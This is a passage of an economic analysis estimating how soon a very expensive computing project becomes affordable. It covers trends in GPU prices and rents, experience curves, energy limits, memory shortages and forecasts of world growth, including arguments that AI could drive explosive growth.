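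| All GPUs, 2006–2021, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | Doubles in 2.46 years | 2.5 | 21 |
| Best-value GPUs, 2006–2021, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | Doubles in 2.95 years | 3.0 | 24 |
| GPUs on Passmark, to 2017, AI Impacts | Tenfold in 12 years | 3.7 | 29 |
| GPU top speed, about 2011–2017, AI Impacts | Tenfold in 10–16 years | 3.0–4.8 | 25–36 |

For AI hardware, 2 to 3 years is the best-supported range, and the baseline's 2.5 years is its midpoint. The faster rates in the upper rows come from the 1990s or from a single change of chip generation, so using them would require a reason to think either is typical of the next two decades. The slowest rates come from one short period and from data that the researchers themselves distrusted.

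### What hardware prices leave out

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) covers only the purchase price, not electricity, cooling or infrastructure. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is narrower because it covers only the chip on its card or module, not the rest of the server or the network that connects thousands of chips.

If an H100 is bought for $26,000 and used around the clock for four years, its purchase price works out to $0.74 an hour. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), customers were paying $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to rent one on a one-year contract. More than half of the rent therefore went on things other than the purchase price, including the owner's interest payments and profit.

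Leaving out the other costs would not affect the halving time if they fell as fast as chip prices, but the price of electricity probably doesn't. SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip industry, equates 50 megawatts of data centre capacity with about 24,000 GB300s, or roughly 2 kilowatts per chip. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of electricity for one chip costs about $5,800. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of around $37,000 for a GB200, so electricity adds about 16% to the cost of the chip.

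Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite a 2019 study by Sun and colleagues of more than 4,000 GPUs, which found that computation per unit of electricity doubled only every three to four years. If the chip's price per operation halves every 2.5 years, the electricity needed per operation halves every 3.5 years, and the price of electricity stays constant, the project would spend nearly as much on electricity as on chips after two decades. The baseline wait would grow from 21 years to about 23.

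At any given date, idle time can affect the cost of a computation more than electricity does. A chip that is idle half the time costs twice as much per operation as one in constant use. *When we pay for AI cloud compute* calculates that the owner of a V100, an older Nvidia chip that costs around $10,000, could earn back the price in four to seven months at typical rents, but only if customers used it constantly. Nordhaus's 2,000 hours of use a year are 23% of the time. Moving from that to constant use would bring a one-time saving, making the hardware more than four times cheaper per operation.

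### Rents rose in 2026

Rents for AI chips fell during 2025. IntuitionLabs reports that Amazon's cloud business cut its H100 price by about 44% that June. Rents later rose as demand for AI chips exceeded supply.

| Chip and type of price | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contracts | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| H100, Silicon Data index | Just under $2 (January 2026) | Close to $3 (August 2026) | About +50% |
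| B200, Silicon Data index | Just under $5 (January 2026) | $5.50–5.80 (August 2026) | About +15% |
| H100, Nebius list price | $3.85 | $4.50 (October 2026) | +17% |
| B200, Nebius list price | $7.15 | $8.50 (October 2026) | +19% |

The contract prices come from SemiAnalysis, and the index figures come from a Russian news report, *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The list prices of Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, come from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

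Sources agree that rents have risen, but not on how much. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from another data company, Ornn, that show rents up 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200 since January. The B200 figure is many times the rise in the Silicon Data index. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

List prices are a poor guide to what customers pay. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Amazon charged $6.88 an hour for an H100 without a long-term commitment, far more than Nebius. SemiAnalysis says most rentals run on privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer, and that posted prices often change only after contract prices do. YipitData (2026), a data vendor, also separates advertised prices from the amounts on customers' invoices.

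Averages of list prices can also mislead because the mix of chips for rent changes. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that the median price in the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026. Much of that rise reflects the arrival of more powerful chips, because most chips in the group were not yet for rent at the start. The median price in the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour over the same period.

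Dividing rent by speed gives a price per operation, which allows different chips to be compared. At the Silicon Data prices, and assuming top speed, a dollar bought about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations on an H100 in January 2026 and 1.6 × 10¹⁸ on a B200. By August, it bought 1.2 × 10¹⁸ on an H100 and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ on a B200. A customer who picked the cheaper option each time would have paid about a quarter more per operation in August. The newer B200 had yet to bring more than a small saving per operation, because owners could charge more for it, although its larger memory may justify a higher rent.

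At the baseline rate, the price of a one-year H100 contract would have fallen from $1.70 in October 2025 to about $1.51 in March 2026. The actual price in March was 55% higher. If rents now fell at the baseline rate from this higher level, the baseline project would take about 16 months longer to become routine. Each further year of flat computing prices would add about 10 months to the delay.

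## Why computing prices fall and what could stop them

Every known cause of falling computing prices eventually runs out. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the computing needs of genetics, describes the long exponential trends in electronics as many S-shaped curves added together. Each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and a newer one takes over. If this is right, the trend will last only as long as engineers keep finding replacements in time.

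### Four sources of cheaper computing

For decades, computing prices fell mainly because transistors got smaller. Factories make chips on discs of silicon called wafers. The number of transistors on a wafer grew faster than the wafer's price, so each transistor got cheaper.

The cost per transistor has probably stopped falling at the leading edge. The consultancy International Business Strategies expected a 2-nanometre wafer to cost $30,000, about 50% more than a wafer of the previous generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. Live in the Future (2026), an unsigned website and so a weak source, puts the gain in density at only 15–23%. Together, these figures imply that each transistor costs 22–30% more. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, had already declared Moore's law dead in economic terms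 one generation earlier.

This matters less for AI chips than it seems to, because silicon is a small part of their price. A wafer has room for at most 87 chips the size of an H100. At $30,000 a wafer, the silicon costs about $350 per chip, or $700 per working chip if half are faulty, and an H100 sells for around $26,000.

Transistors are also still shrinking, though more slowly. TechInsights' *Behind the Headlines* reports that IBM has stacked transistors on top of each other to reach about twice the density of the 2-nanometre chip it showed in 2021. That doubling took about five years instead of two. TechInsights expects stacking to keep density rising until sometime between 2040 and 2050, roughly when the baseline project becomes routine. But new chip technology takes years to get from the laboratory to the factory, and the manufacturer Rapidus does not plan to make IBM's 2021 technology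 in volume until 2027.

Better chip design gets more work out of the same transistors. According to Nvidia's own breakdown, more complex instructions raised chip speed far more than better manufacturing did. A complex instruction starts a block of multiplications with one command, so the chip does less work reading commands. Once that work is close to zero, designers can gain little more by reducing it.

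Specialisation for AI works in a similar way. A GPU shares its control circuits among many arithmetic units, and a chip built only for AI, such as Google's TPU, shares them among even more. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, give figures that suggest how much of this saving is left. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. They assume that at least a third of those serve 16-bit arithmetic, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800, so the overhead is about tenfold. Removing all of it would be equivalent to about eight years of progress at the baseline rate, but a chip needs some control circuits, so the real gain must be smaller.

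Higher production volume also lowers prices. Manufacturers such as TSMC make chips for many designers, which keeps expensive equipment busy and spreads research costs over more customers, as Conversable Economist (2025) explains. Engineers also learn from making more chips. Unlike the other causes of falling prices, production volume depends directly on how much customers buy.

### Price against time, or against production

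The affordability argument assumes that prices fall with time:

price after t years = present price × exp(−rt)

This is the generalised form of Moore's law. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, ties the price to production instead. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. Let Q be cumulative production, the number of units made so far, and Q₀ its present value. Then

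price = present price × (Q / Q₀)^(−α)

The exponent α measures how quickly costs fall with experience. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by a fraction 1 − 2^(−α), which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) calls the learning rate. With α = 0.4, for example, the price falls 24% per doubling.

The two laws give the same forecast if cumulative production grows exponentially. Suppose it grows at a continuous rate q, so that Q = Q₀ × exp(qt). Putting this into Wright's formula gives

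price after t years = present price × exp(−αqt)

which is Moore's law with r = αq.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both laws and four others on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. As in Farmer and Lafond's tests, it made forecasts as if from past dates and checked them against what happened next.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The gap widened at long horizons, where the evidence against Moore's law was borderline statistically significant. A law based only on each year's production did worse at short horizons, which suggests that experience matters as well as the scale of current output. Nagy and colleagues dropped a formula that combined time and cumulative production because it fitted past data well but forecast badly.

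The near-tie is little evidence of which law is right, because in almost every case production had grown roughly exponentially and the measured α was close to the value that r = αq requires. Telling the laws apart requires technologies whose production growth changed sharply, and the database had too few of them. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, also found Wright's law only slightly ahead, and it had few forecasts at the longest horizons.

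### If spending stops growing faster than the economy

Under Moore's law, a funder can wait for computing prices to fall, but under Wright's law someone has to keep buying computers in the meantime. Without those purchases, nobody would gain the experience that makes computing cheaper.

The premises of the affordability argument are then no longer independent. Suppose AI spending has been growing quickly and then settles at a fixed share of world output. Production is spending divided by price, so in the long run it grows at g + r, where g is the growth rate of output. Wright's law makes r equal to α times that rate. Solving for r gives

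r = αg / (1 − α)

This holds for α below 1. The result depends heavily on how fast production was growing before spending levelled off. The table shows how long the baseline project takes under two possible histories if spending keeps pace with 5% economic growth from now on. Both histories produce the baseline halving time of 2.5 years.

| Past doubling time of cumulative computing production | Past growth in spending | Fall in price per doubling | Long-run price halving time | Wait for the baseline project |
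|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 7% a year | 43% | 3.6 years | 24 years |
| 1 year | 52% a year | 24% | 21 years | 68 years |

If past spending grew only a little faster than the economy, levelling off adds little to the wait, but if a spending boom drove most of the growth in production, the end of the boom adds almost half a century.

The 68-year figure is probably too pessimistic. After adjusting for short number formats, AI chip prices halved about every 2.4 years from 2023 to 2025, almost the same rate as from 2006 to 2021. Under a strict version of Wright's law, the recent boom in spending should have made prices fall faster. Rising profit margins may have hidden some of the effect, and three years is a short period. Much of the relevant experience also probably comes from making all kinds of chips, including those for phones and PCs, so a slowdown in AI spending alone would have less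 effect on how fast prices fall.

Spending on AI now funds much of the progress in chipmaking. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* argues that advanced manufacturing has become a premium product and is no longer a general way to lower costs. It suggests that without AI customers, the industry would probably have faced much tighter limits. A forecast that assumes AI spending will level off should therefore also assume that computing prices will take longer to halve.

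### More researchers and costlier factories

The trend has also needed a growing amount of research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat the rate of progress as a product:

rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If the pace of doubling stayed the same, each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by the same factor.

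Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that this result is unsurprising. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so one more doubling added far more transistors than any earlier one. On this view, exponential growth was never the natural baseline, and "harder" is an odd word for what happened. That is a fair point about interpretation, but the affordability argument depends on exponential growth continuing, and each doubling took more people than the last.

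An 18-fold rise in the number of researchers over 25 doublings of density means each doubling took about 12% more researchers than the one before. To keep density doubling every two years until 2047, the industry would need more than three times as many researchers as today. That increase is large but not impossible, since world output would also nearly triple in the baseline case. If the number of researchers stayed flat and the next doubling took two years, the seventh would take four years.

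Chip factories are getting more expensive too. Rock's law, which Intel co-founder Gordon Moore attributed to board member Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a new factory doubles every four years. International Business Strategies put the cost of a 2-nanometre factory at around $28 billion, compared with $20 billion for a previous-generation factory of similar capacity. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, puts the cost of the Terafab, a factory that Tesla and SpaceX plan to build in Texas, at $20–25 billion.

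These costs have grown more slowly than Rock's law implies. *The Fab visualizations*, an unsigned history, puts the cost of a new factory in 1980 at roughly $200 million. Doubling every four years from there would have brought it to almost $500 billion by the mid-2020s. The actual rise to $28 billion is a doubling about every six years, although the 1980 figure is rough. At that slower pace, a factory in 2047 would cost around $290 billion.

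Whether such an expensive factory would stop prices from falling depends on how many chips it sells. A $28 billion factory that makes 50,000 wafers a month for five years adds about $9,300 to the cost of each wafer, or a little over $100 for a chip the size of an H100. AI chip buyers would hardly notice. The bigger danger is that very few companies could afford to build the factory. TSMC already spends 30–50% of its revenue on buildings and equipment, according to Conversable Economist, and has to commit the money years before it knows what demand will be. A fall in demand could therefore cancel a whole generation of factories, so the price trend depends on spending in this way too.

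### How much energy each operation needs

Even free chips would need electricity, so the energy per operation sets a floor under the price of computing. Ho and colleagues estimated that floor for CMOS, the technology in almost all of today's processors.

According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B × T × ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Real transistors need perhaps ten to a hundred times as much energy to work reliably. Chips also use energy to charge the wires that carry data. Sending one bit across a modern chip takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit calculation.

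The model adds these two costs:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Capacitance measures how much charge a wire takes up at a given voltage. For each quantity, Ho and colleagues chose a range that future engineers might plausibly reach. For instance, the voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts today to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. They then drew random values from all the ranges many times to get a spread of possible limits.

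The central estimate is that chips could become about 207 times as energy-efficient as the H100 before reaching their limit. The typical error is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of GPUs. At that pace, starting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the central estimate in about 2043, and the low and high ends of the range in about 2037 and 2049.

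The baseline project could still become routine if computing reached this limit. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of electricity for an H100 costs about a tenth as much as the chip. If electricity makes up a tenth of the project's $1.28 trillion cost, a 207-fold gain cuts that part from $128 billion to $0.6 billion, which fits within the $3.6 billion routine budget of 2047. With only a 40-fold gain, electricity would take up most of that budget.

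The energy limit delays larger projects much more. In the simple calculation, a project that would cost an entire year of world output today becomes routine after 35 years, when 0.001% of world output is about $7 billion. But at the central energy limit, its electricity alone would still cost $62 billion if electricity prices do not change. Once computing reaches that limit, only economic growth could make the project more affordable, and the wait would be about 80 years rather than 35. The rule that a hundredfold error in a project's size changes the wait by only 14 years therefore does not hold for projects this large.

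One reply is that the limit applies only to today's kind of chip. An ordinary transistor loses nearly all its stored energy as heat when it switches. Reversible computing would recover most of that energy, and Landauer's minimum does not apply to operations that erase no information. Ho and colleagues leave reversible computing out of their estimate and note that it would require a substantial redesign of the hardware. They also exclude optical links, which would directly reduce the energy used by wires, and designs that compute inside the memory to shorten the distance data travels.

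The history of computing gives this reply some support. Nordhaus's price series runs from mechanical adding machines to microchips, and prices fell across several changes of technology, though at very different rates. There is no price record for large reversible computers, so a forecaster has to assume separately that they will arrive on time and continue the old trend.

### The shortages of 2026

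Under both Moore's and Wright's laws, prices follow costs. But prices can rise for a few years even as costs fall, because factories take years to build and buyers bid against each other for what the existing ones produce.

Memory chips show how sharply computing prices can rise. AI chips need large amounts of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, usually in a stacked form called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026) reports that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while the quantity shipped rose only about 4%, so the average price was about 4.5 times as high. One common type of memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 by September 2026. At the start of 2026, the research firm TrendForce expected contract prices to rise 90–95% in one quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse*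 (2026).

HBM now competes with ordinary memory for factory space. Zafar, in *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*, explains that some ordinary memory has become more profitable per wafer than HBM, so suppliers can demand more for HBM too. TechRadar quotes an analyst who expects the newest HBM to approach $4 per gigabit. At that price, an AI chip with 288 gigabytes would need about $9,200 of memory, a quarter of the price of a GB200.

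Memory was slowing the fall in computing prices even before the shortage. In the years after 2010, a dollar bought only about 18% more memory each year, so the price of memory halved every 4.2 years. If memory starts at a quarter of the cost of computing and returns to that pace, while the price of everything else halves every 2.5 years, the baseline wait grows from 21 years to about 26, because memory eventually makes up most of the cost.

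*The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* (Hindustan Times) reports that new factories will not relieve the shortage until at least 2028, and that SK Hynix, one of the three big memory makers, has sold its output through 2029. Price increases slowed in late 2026, but industry sources cited in Han (2026), *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, expect the leading manufacturers to supply 30–50% less for two or three quarters.

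Electricity supply can similarly delay a project. At about $37,000 and 2 kilowatts per chip, $1.28 trillion would buy about 35 million of today's best AI chips. They would draw about 69 gigawatts, as much as 70 large nuclear reactors produce, and no grid could connect that much load quickly at any price. Power delays also raise costs for smaller buyers. A chip with a four-year life that sits idle for its first six months for lack of power costs 14% more per operation. Waiting does help with electricity, though, because the same computation would need only about 0.3 gigawatts in 2047 if energy efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years.

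### Profit margins

High demand also lets chip designers charge far more than their chips cost to make. Ho and colleagues note that the power bill for AI hardware is becoming comparable to its manufacturing cost. They estimate that an H100 uses around $3,000 of power over its lifetime and put its price at $30,000, which implies that most of the price covers research, overheads and profit.

Google's TPU v6e delivers two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, which suggests how much a buyer could save by avoiding the markup. Saving that much on the whole project would bring the baseline date forward by nearly three years. A government that paid for its own chip production might get some of that saving early.

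Lower profit margins can produce this saving only once. If competition pushes margins down in the next few years, computing prices will fall unusually fast, and a forecaster who extends that trend will wrongly treat the drop in margins as an improvement in technology.

### A delay or an end?

The affordability argument depends mostly on how fast computing prices fall, while shortages and profit margins affect the price level. A shortage that permanently doubled the price of computing would delay the point at which the baseline project becomes routine by only about two years. If the price came back down before 2047, there would be no delay.

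Memory prices have fallen after earlier peaks. TechRadar reports that server memory peaked at about $1 per gigabit in 2018 and later sold for 20 to 30 cents, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. The average price charged by the memory maker Micron fell by almost half in its 2023 financial year and rose by about 180% in 2026, according to Libnanews' *AMR Price* (2026). The present shortage looks likely to last longer than earlier ones because buyers are signing contracts of up to five years and paying part of the cost in advance. Those payments also help to finance new factories, so the shortage looks likely to delay the next fall in prices, not prevent it.

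A lasting slowdown is more likely to come from spending that levels off or from the energy limit. If prices halve every 2.5 years until 2041 and every 10 years after that, the baseline project becomes routine after 32 years instead of 21. If prices stop falling in 2041, it takes 56 years.

A slowdown seems much more likely than a complete stop, because the causes of cheaper computing are unlikely to all run out in the same year. But forecasters who assume that computing prices will halve every 2.5 years for two decades are also assuming that someone will keep paying for more researchers, bigger factories and more chips.

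## Whether the world economy grows five percent a year

World output grows by about 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. After adjusting, the rate is a little over 3%, or about 2.6% at market exchange rates, which is the better measure for a project that buys chips at world prices. This correction adds less than two years to the 21-year wait in the baseline case, but far more if computing prices fall slowly. Some researchers expect AI to push growth well past 5%.

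### Where the figure comes from

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that the world economy "now doubles in 15 years or so". That implies growth of about 4.7% a year (2^(1/15) − 1).

Hanson divides history into eras of steady growth, in which the number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, the number of farmers every 900 years and industrial output every 15 years. He then asks what would happen if growth sped up again by a similar factor, between 60 and 250. His argument would change little if output now doubled every 20 years instead of every 15.

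He also described growth between 1950 and 2003 as relatively steady, based on a graph by the economic historian Angus Maddison. But the averages in Maddison's book *The World Economy* (2001) show a large drop in growth after 1973.

| Period | Real growth of world output per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.9% | 75 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.9% | 37 years |
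| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–1998 | 3.0% | 23 years |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 19 years |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% | 23 years |
| 2027 (forecast) | 3.4% | 21 years |

The first five rows are Maddison's. The 2000–2019 average is an IMF figure cited in NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth* (2026). The last three rows are the IMF's October 2026 figures, as given in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

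Growth came close to 5% only between 1950 and 1973. Europe and Japan were rebuilding after the war and catching up with American technology, and the world's population was growing by about 1.9% a year. Output per person rose by 2.9% a year, the fastest rate in the table, but the same rate today would not produce 5% growth without the same growth in population.

The latest figures come from an unusual year, but the underlying growth rate is also below 5%. According to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026), investment in AI is offsetting the damage from war in the Middle East and high oil prices. Before the war, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) forecast growth of 3.3% for 2026, slightly above the October figure.

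### How three percent becomes five

The measured growth rate of the world economy depends on whether inflation is removed and how much weight each country gets in the world total.

The IMF's headline growth rates are adjusted for inflation and weight countries by purchasing power. This gives poorer countries, many of which are growing quickly, more weight than they would have at market exchange rates. The United States makes up about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates but only about 15% at purchasing power parity. The IMF expects its economy to grow by 2.3% in 2026, so giving it less weight raises the world average. India, which the IMF expects to grow by 7%, gains weight. The IMF's April forecast for world growth in 2026, published in *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026), is 3.1% with purchasing power weights and 2.6% at market exchange rates.

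Inflation makes a bigger difference. The rates below come from the tables in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2026.

| Measure of world output | Average growth, 2018–2026 | Forecast growth, 2025–2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Real, market exchange rates | 2.6% | 2.4–2.6% |
| Current dollars, market exchange rates | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Current dollars, purchasing power parity | 6.7% | 5.2% |

World output in current dollars does grow about 5% a year. The mistake is combining that rate with computing prices in constant dollars.

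If real growth and inflation are both 2.5%, output grows by about 5% a year in current dollars. Computing prices halve every 2.5 years in constant dollars, but inflation makes them fall a little more slowly in current dollars. The table shows the wait for the baseline project under each combination.

| Computing prices | World output | r | g | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant dollars | Constant dollars | 0.277 | 0.025 | 23 years |
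| Current dollars | Current dollars | 0.253 | 0.049 | 23 years |
| Constant dollars | Current dollars | 0.277 | 0.049 | 21 years |

The third row shows the mistake. The same mistake shortens the calculated wait from 73 years to 58 if computing prices take 10 years to halve, and from 280 years to about 140 if they stop falling.

The mistake also inflates the budget. After 23 years of growth at 2.5%, world output is about $226 trillion in 2026 dollars, and 0.001% of that is $2.3 billion. The baseline case, which used 5% growth, ended with a budget of $3.6 billion.

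Market exchange rates suit this project better, because chips sell at world prices. Strictly, the forecaster should also adjust chip prices and world output for the same inflation. Because chip prices are in dollars, this should be US inflation, which averaged roughly 3% a year between 2018 and 2026. Subtracting 3% from the 4.7% in the table leaves about 1.7%. This is lower than the IMF's 2.6% because other countries' currencies lost value against the dollar, after allowing for inflation, so their output could buy fewer chips. Exchange rates can also move the other way, and the movements should largely cancel over several decades, so 2.5% seems a fair central figure.

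For a single country's project, the growth of that country's economy matters more than the world average. The IMF's October forecast for growth in 2026 is 1.1% for the euro area and 4.5% for China. If an American project's budget grew only with US output, it would rise by 2.3% a year.

### Forecasts over fifty years

The affordability calculation depends on an average growth rate over decades, but the IMF forecasts only about five years ahead. *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) forecasts growth to 2100 using both a survey of experts and a statistical method. The statistical method uses only slow movements in past data, because booms and recessions are of little use for predicting growth over the next century. The paper's main result is median growth of 2.1% a year in output per person, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage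 points.

Population growth comes on top of that. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would rise from a little over 8 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. That adds only about 0.4% a year over the next half century, compared with 1.9% in the period when economic growth last came close to 5%. Adding the 0.4% to the earlier figure gives economic growth of about 2.5% a year, the same as the recent rate at market exchange rates.

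The range within one standard deviation of that rate is 1.4% to 3.6% a year. After 50 years, the economy would be twice its present size at the lower rate and almost six times at the higher one. At 5%, it would be 11.5 times as large.

For world output to grow by 5% with so little population growth, output per person would have to rise by about 4.5% a year. That is more than two standard deviations above the median, and if the forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of growth that fast is about one in 70. The real chance is probably higher, because a normal distribution gives little probability to a break with the past like the Industrial Revolution, and because Christensen and colleagues finished their work before the current AI boom.

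In *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, Müller, Stock and Watson (2022) modelled output per person in 113 countries together, using data from 1900 to 2017. Output in some groups of countries moves together, so one country's record can improve the forecast for another. Modelling the countries together gave narrower forecast ranges than treating each country alone, but the ranges for growth over the next century remained very wide.

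Slower population growth may also reduce growth in output per person, if fewer people means fewer researchers. As the previous section described, doubling the density of chips takes more and more researchers. If the same is true of technology in general, a world population that stopped growing would produce fewer new ideas, unless a larger share of people went into research or machines did some of the work.

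### The case for much faster growth

That last possibility is central to the argument that AI will raise growth. Economists commonly write output as

output = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines and buildings, and L is the number of workers. The exponent α is about one third. Doubling the machines without adding workers therefore raises output by only 26%, and each further doubling costs twice as much as the last. Growth from investment alone runs down.

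If AI systems could do everything that workers do, the economy could build workers as well as machines. Doubling both would double output, and the extra output could be invested in the next doubling. A shortage of people would no longer limit investment. AI systems doing research would also keep improving A, so growth would speed up over time.

Tom Davidson (2021) developed this argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, enough to double it in under three years. He argues that a similar feedback operated for most of history. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback weakened once richer families began to have fewer children, and AI could restore it because nothing similar limits the number of AI workers.

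Hanson made a related argument in 2008, although he expected the new workers to be computer copies of human brains. If most of the workforce runs on computers, the cost of a worker falls as fast as the price of computing. If that price halves every 2.5 years, the same money would employ 16 times as many workers after a decade.

The strength of this case depends on whether AI can take over nearly all work. Suppose AI makes half of today's tasks free, but the economy still needs the other half in fixed proportion. People and machines can move to the remaining tasks, so output doubles and then stops growing, however good AI becomes at the tasks it already does. If AI makes 90% of tasks free, output can rise tenfold. Rapid growth can last only as long as AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks, including building, farming, caring for people and making chips.

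Hanson accepts this point for smaller inventions. He notes that manufacturing was under 10% of US output, so even a machine that made goods almost for free would have a modest effect. By the arithmetic above, it would produce a one-time gain of about 11%. He thinks replacing human labour would be different because wages made up about two thirds of income in rich countries.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, shortages of physical inputs and the difficulty of making AI systems do what their owners want. They think most of these objections are unlikely to be decisive. They find explosive growth plausible if AI can substitute broadly for human labour, but say that high confidence in it is not yet justified. It remains unclear how strictly governments would regulate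 AI, how much physical production would limit growth and how quickly automation could spread.

These arguments are persuasive about growth after AI can do almost any job, but much less informative about growth before then, the period that matters for affording a large project. The IMF expects far smaller effects over the next few years. The Nation Thailand's *IMF keeps Thailand at 1.6% growth; warns on AI stocks bubble* (2026) reports the IMF's January estimate that adopting new technologies could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth in the medium term. The top of that range would raise the October forecast for 2026 to 3.9% on the headline measure. A moderate fall in share prices, however, could have taken 0.4 points off growth in 2026.

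### What AI investment implies about growth

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates future growth from technology companies' spending. It is a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research and has not been peer reviewed. If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are not wasting their shareholders' money, AI must become productive enough to earn it back. The size of the spending then shows how much improvement the companies expect.

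The five companies spent $155 billion on equipment and buildings in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this spending only replaced what wore out, and that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. Under these assumptions, the companies' equipment was worth $155 billion / 0.25, or $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027, they spend a total of $2,452 billion.

In the model, the amount of equipment a company wants rises in proportion to how productive AI is. If productivity jumps by a factor m, the stock must grow by the same factor, and the companies must also replace the equipment that wears out along the way:

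2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + m − 1 + 3 × 0.25 × m)

Solving this gives m = 2.7. The total includes an estimated $1,090 billion for 2027, for which none of the companies had given formal guidance. If spending stayed at the $755 billion forecast for 2026, m would be 2.4.

If the AI sector's output jumps to 2.7 times its previous level, it adds only about 5% to the economy at first, because the sector starts at 3.1% of total output and the increase is 1.7 times that. Larger effects require more jumps. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030, which produces three scenarios.

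| Scenario | Probability | Total rise in AI productivity | Addition to US output by 2030 | Same amount as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate: no further jump | 25% | 2.7-fold | 5% | 1.4% |
| Transformative: one more | 50% | 7.2-fold | 20% | 5% |
| "Singularity": two more | 25% | 19.5-fold | 58% | 15% |

The model uses US data, so the last column converts its gains to world growth, based on the United States producing about a quarter of world output. Over seven years, the gains in the three scenarios add about 0.2, 0.7 and 2.0 percentage points a year to world growth. Starting from 2.5%, only the top scenario comes near 5%. The converted figures may be too low because they leave out spending by Chinese companies.

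The range is wide mainly because of the 50% probabilities, which the investment data do not support. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty about whether a jump happens. They also assume that any later jump will be as large as the first. The data can support only the moderate scenario, and only if managers are right about the first jump.

The five companies may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter point to the late 1990s, when companies built far more fibre-optic capacity than customers wanted. Companies may also overspend because each hopes to win a market that only a few can dominate. When Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company alone, the implied jump is still at least twofold, but that test does not help if all five are too optimistic.

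At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024, based on which tasks AI can do, that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. The gain in Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario is several times as large.

They use share prices to estimate the chance of a further jump after 2030. S&P 500 companies pay dividends worth about 1% of their share price, so if investors want a real return of 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A 4% yearly chance of a 2.7-fold jump gives roughly that rate of expected growth. This step is weaker than the first because it treats expected growth across the whole stock market as growth in the AI sector, and because the result depends on the return investors are assumed to want. If they wanted only 6%, the implied growth would be 5%.

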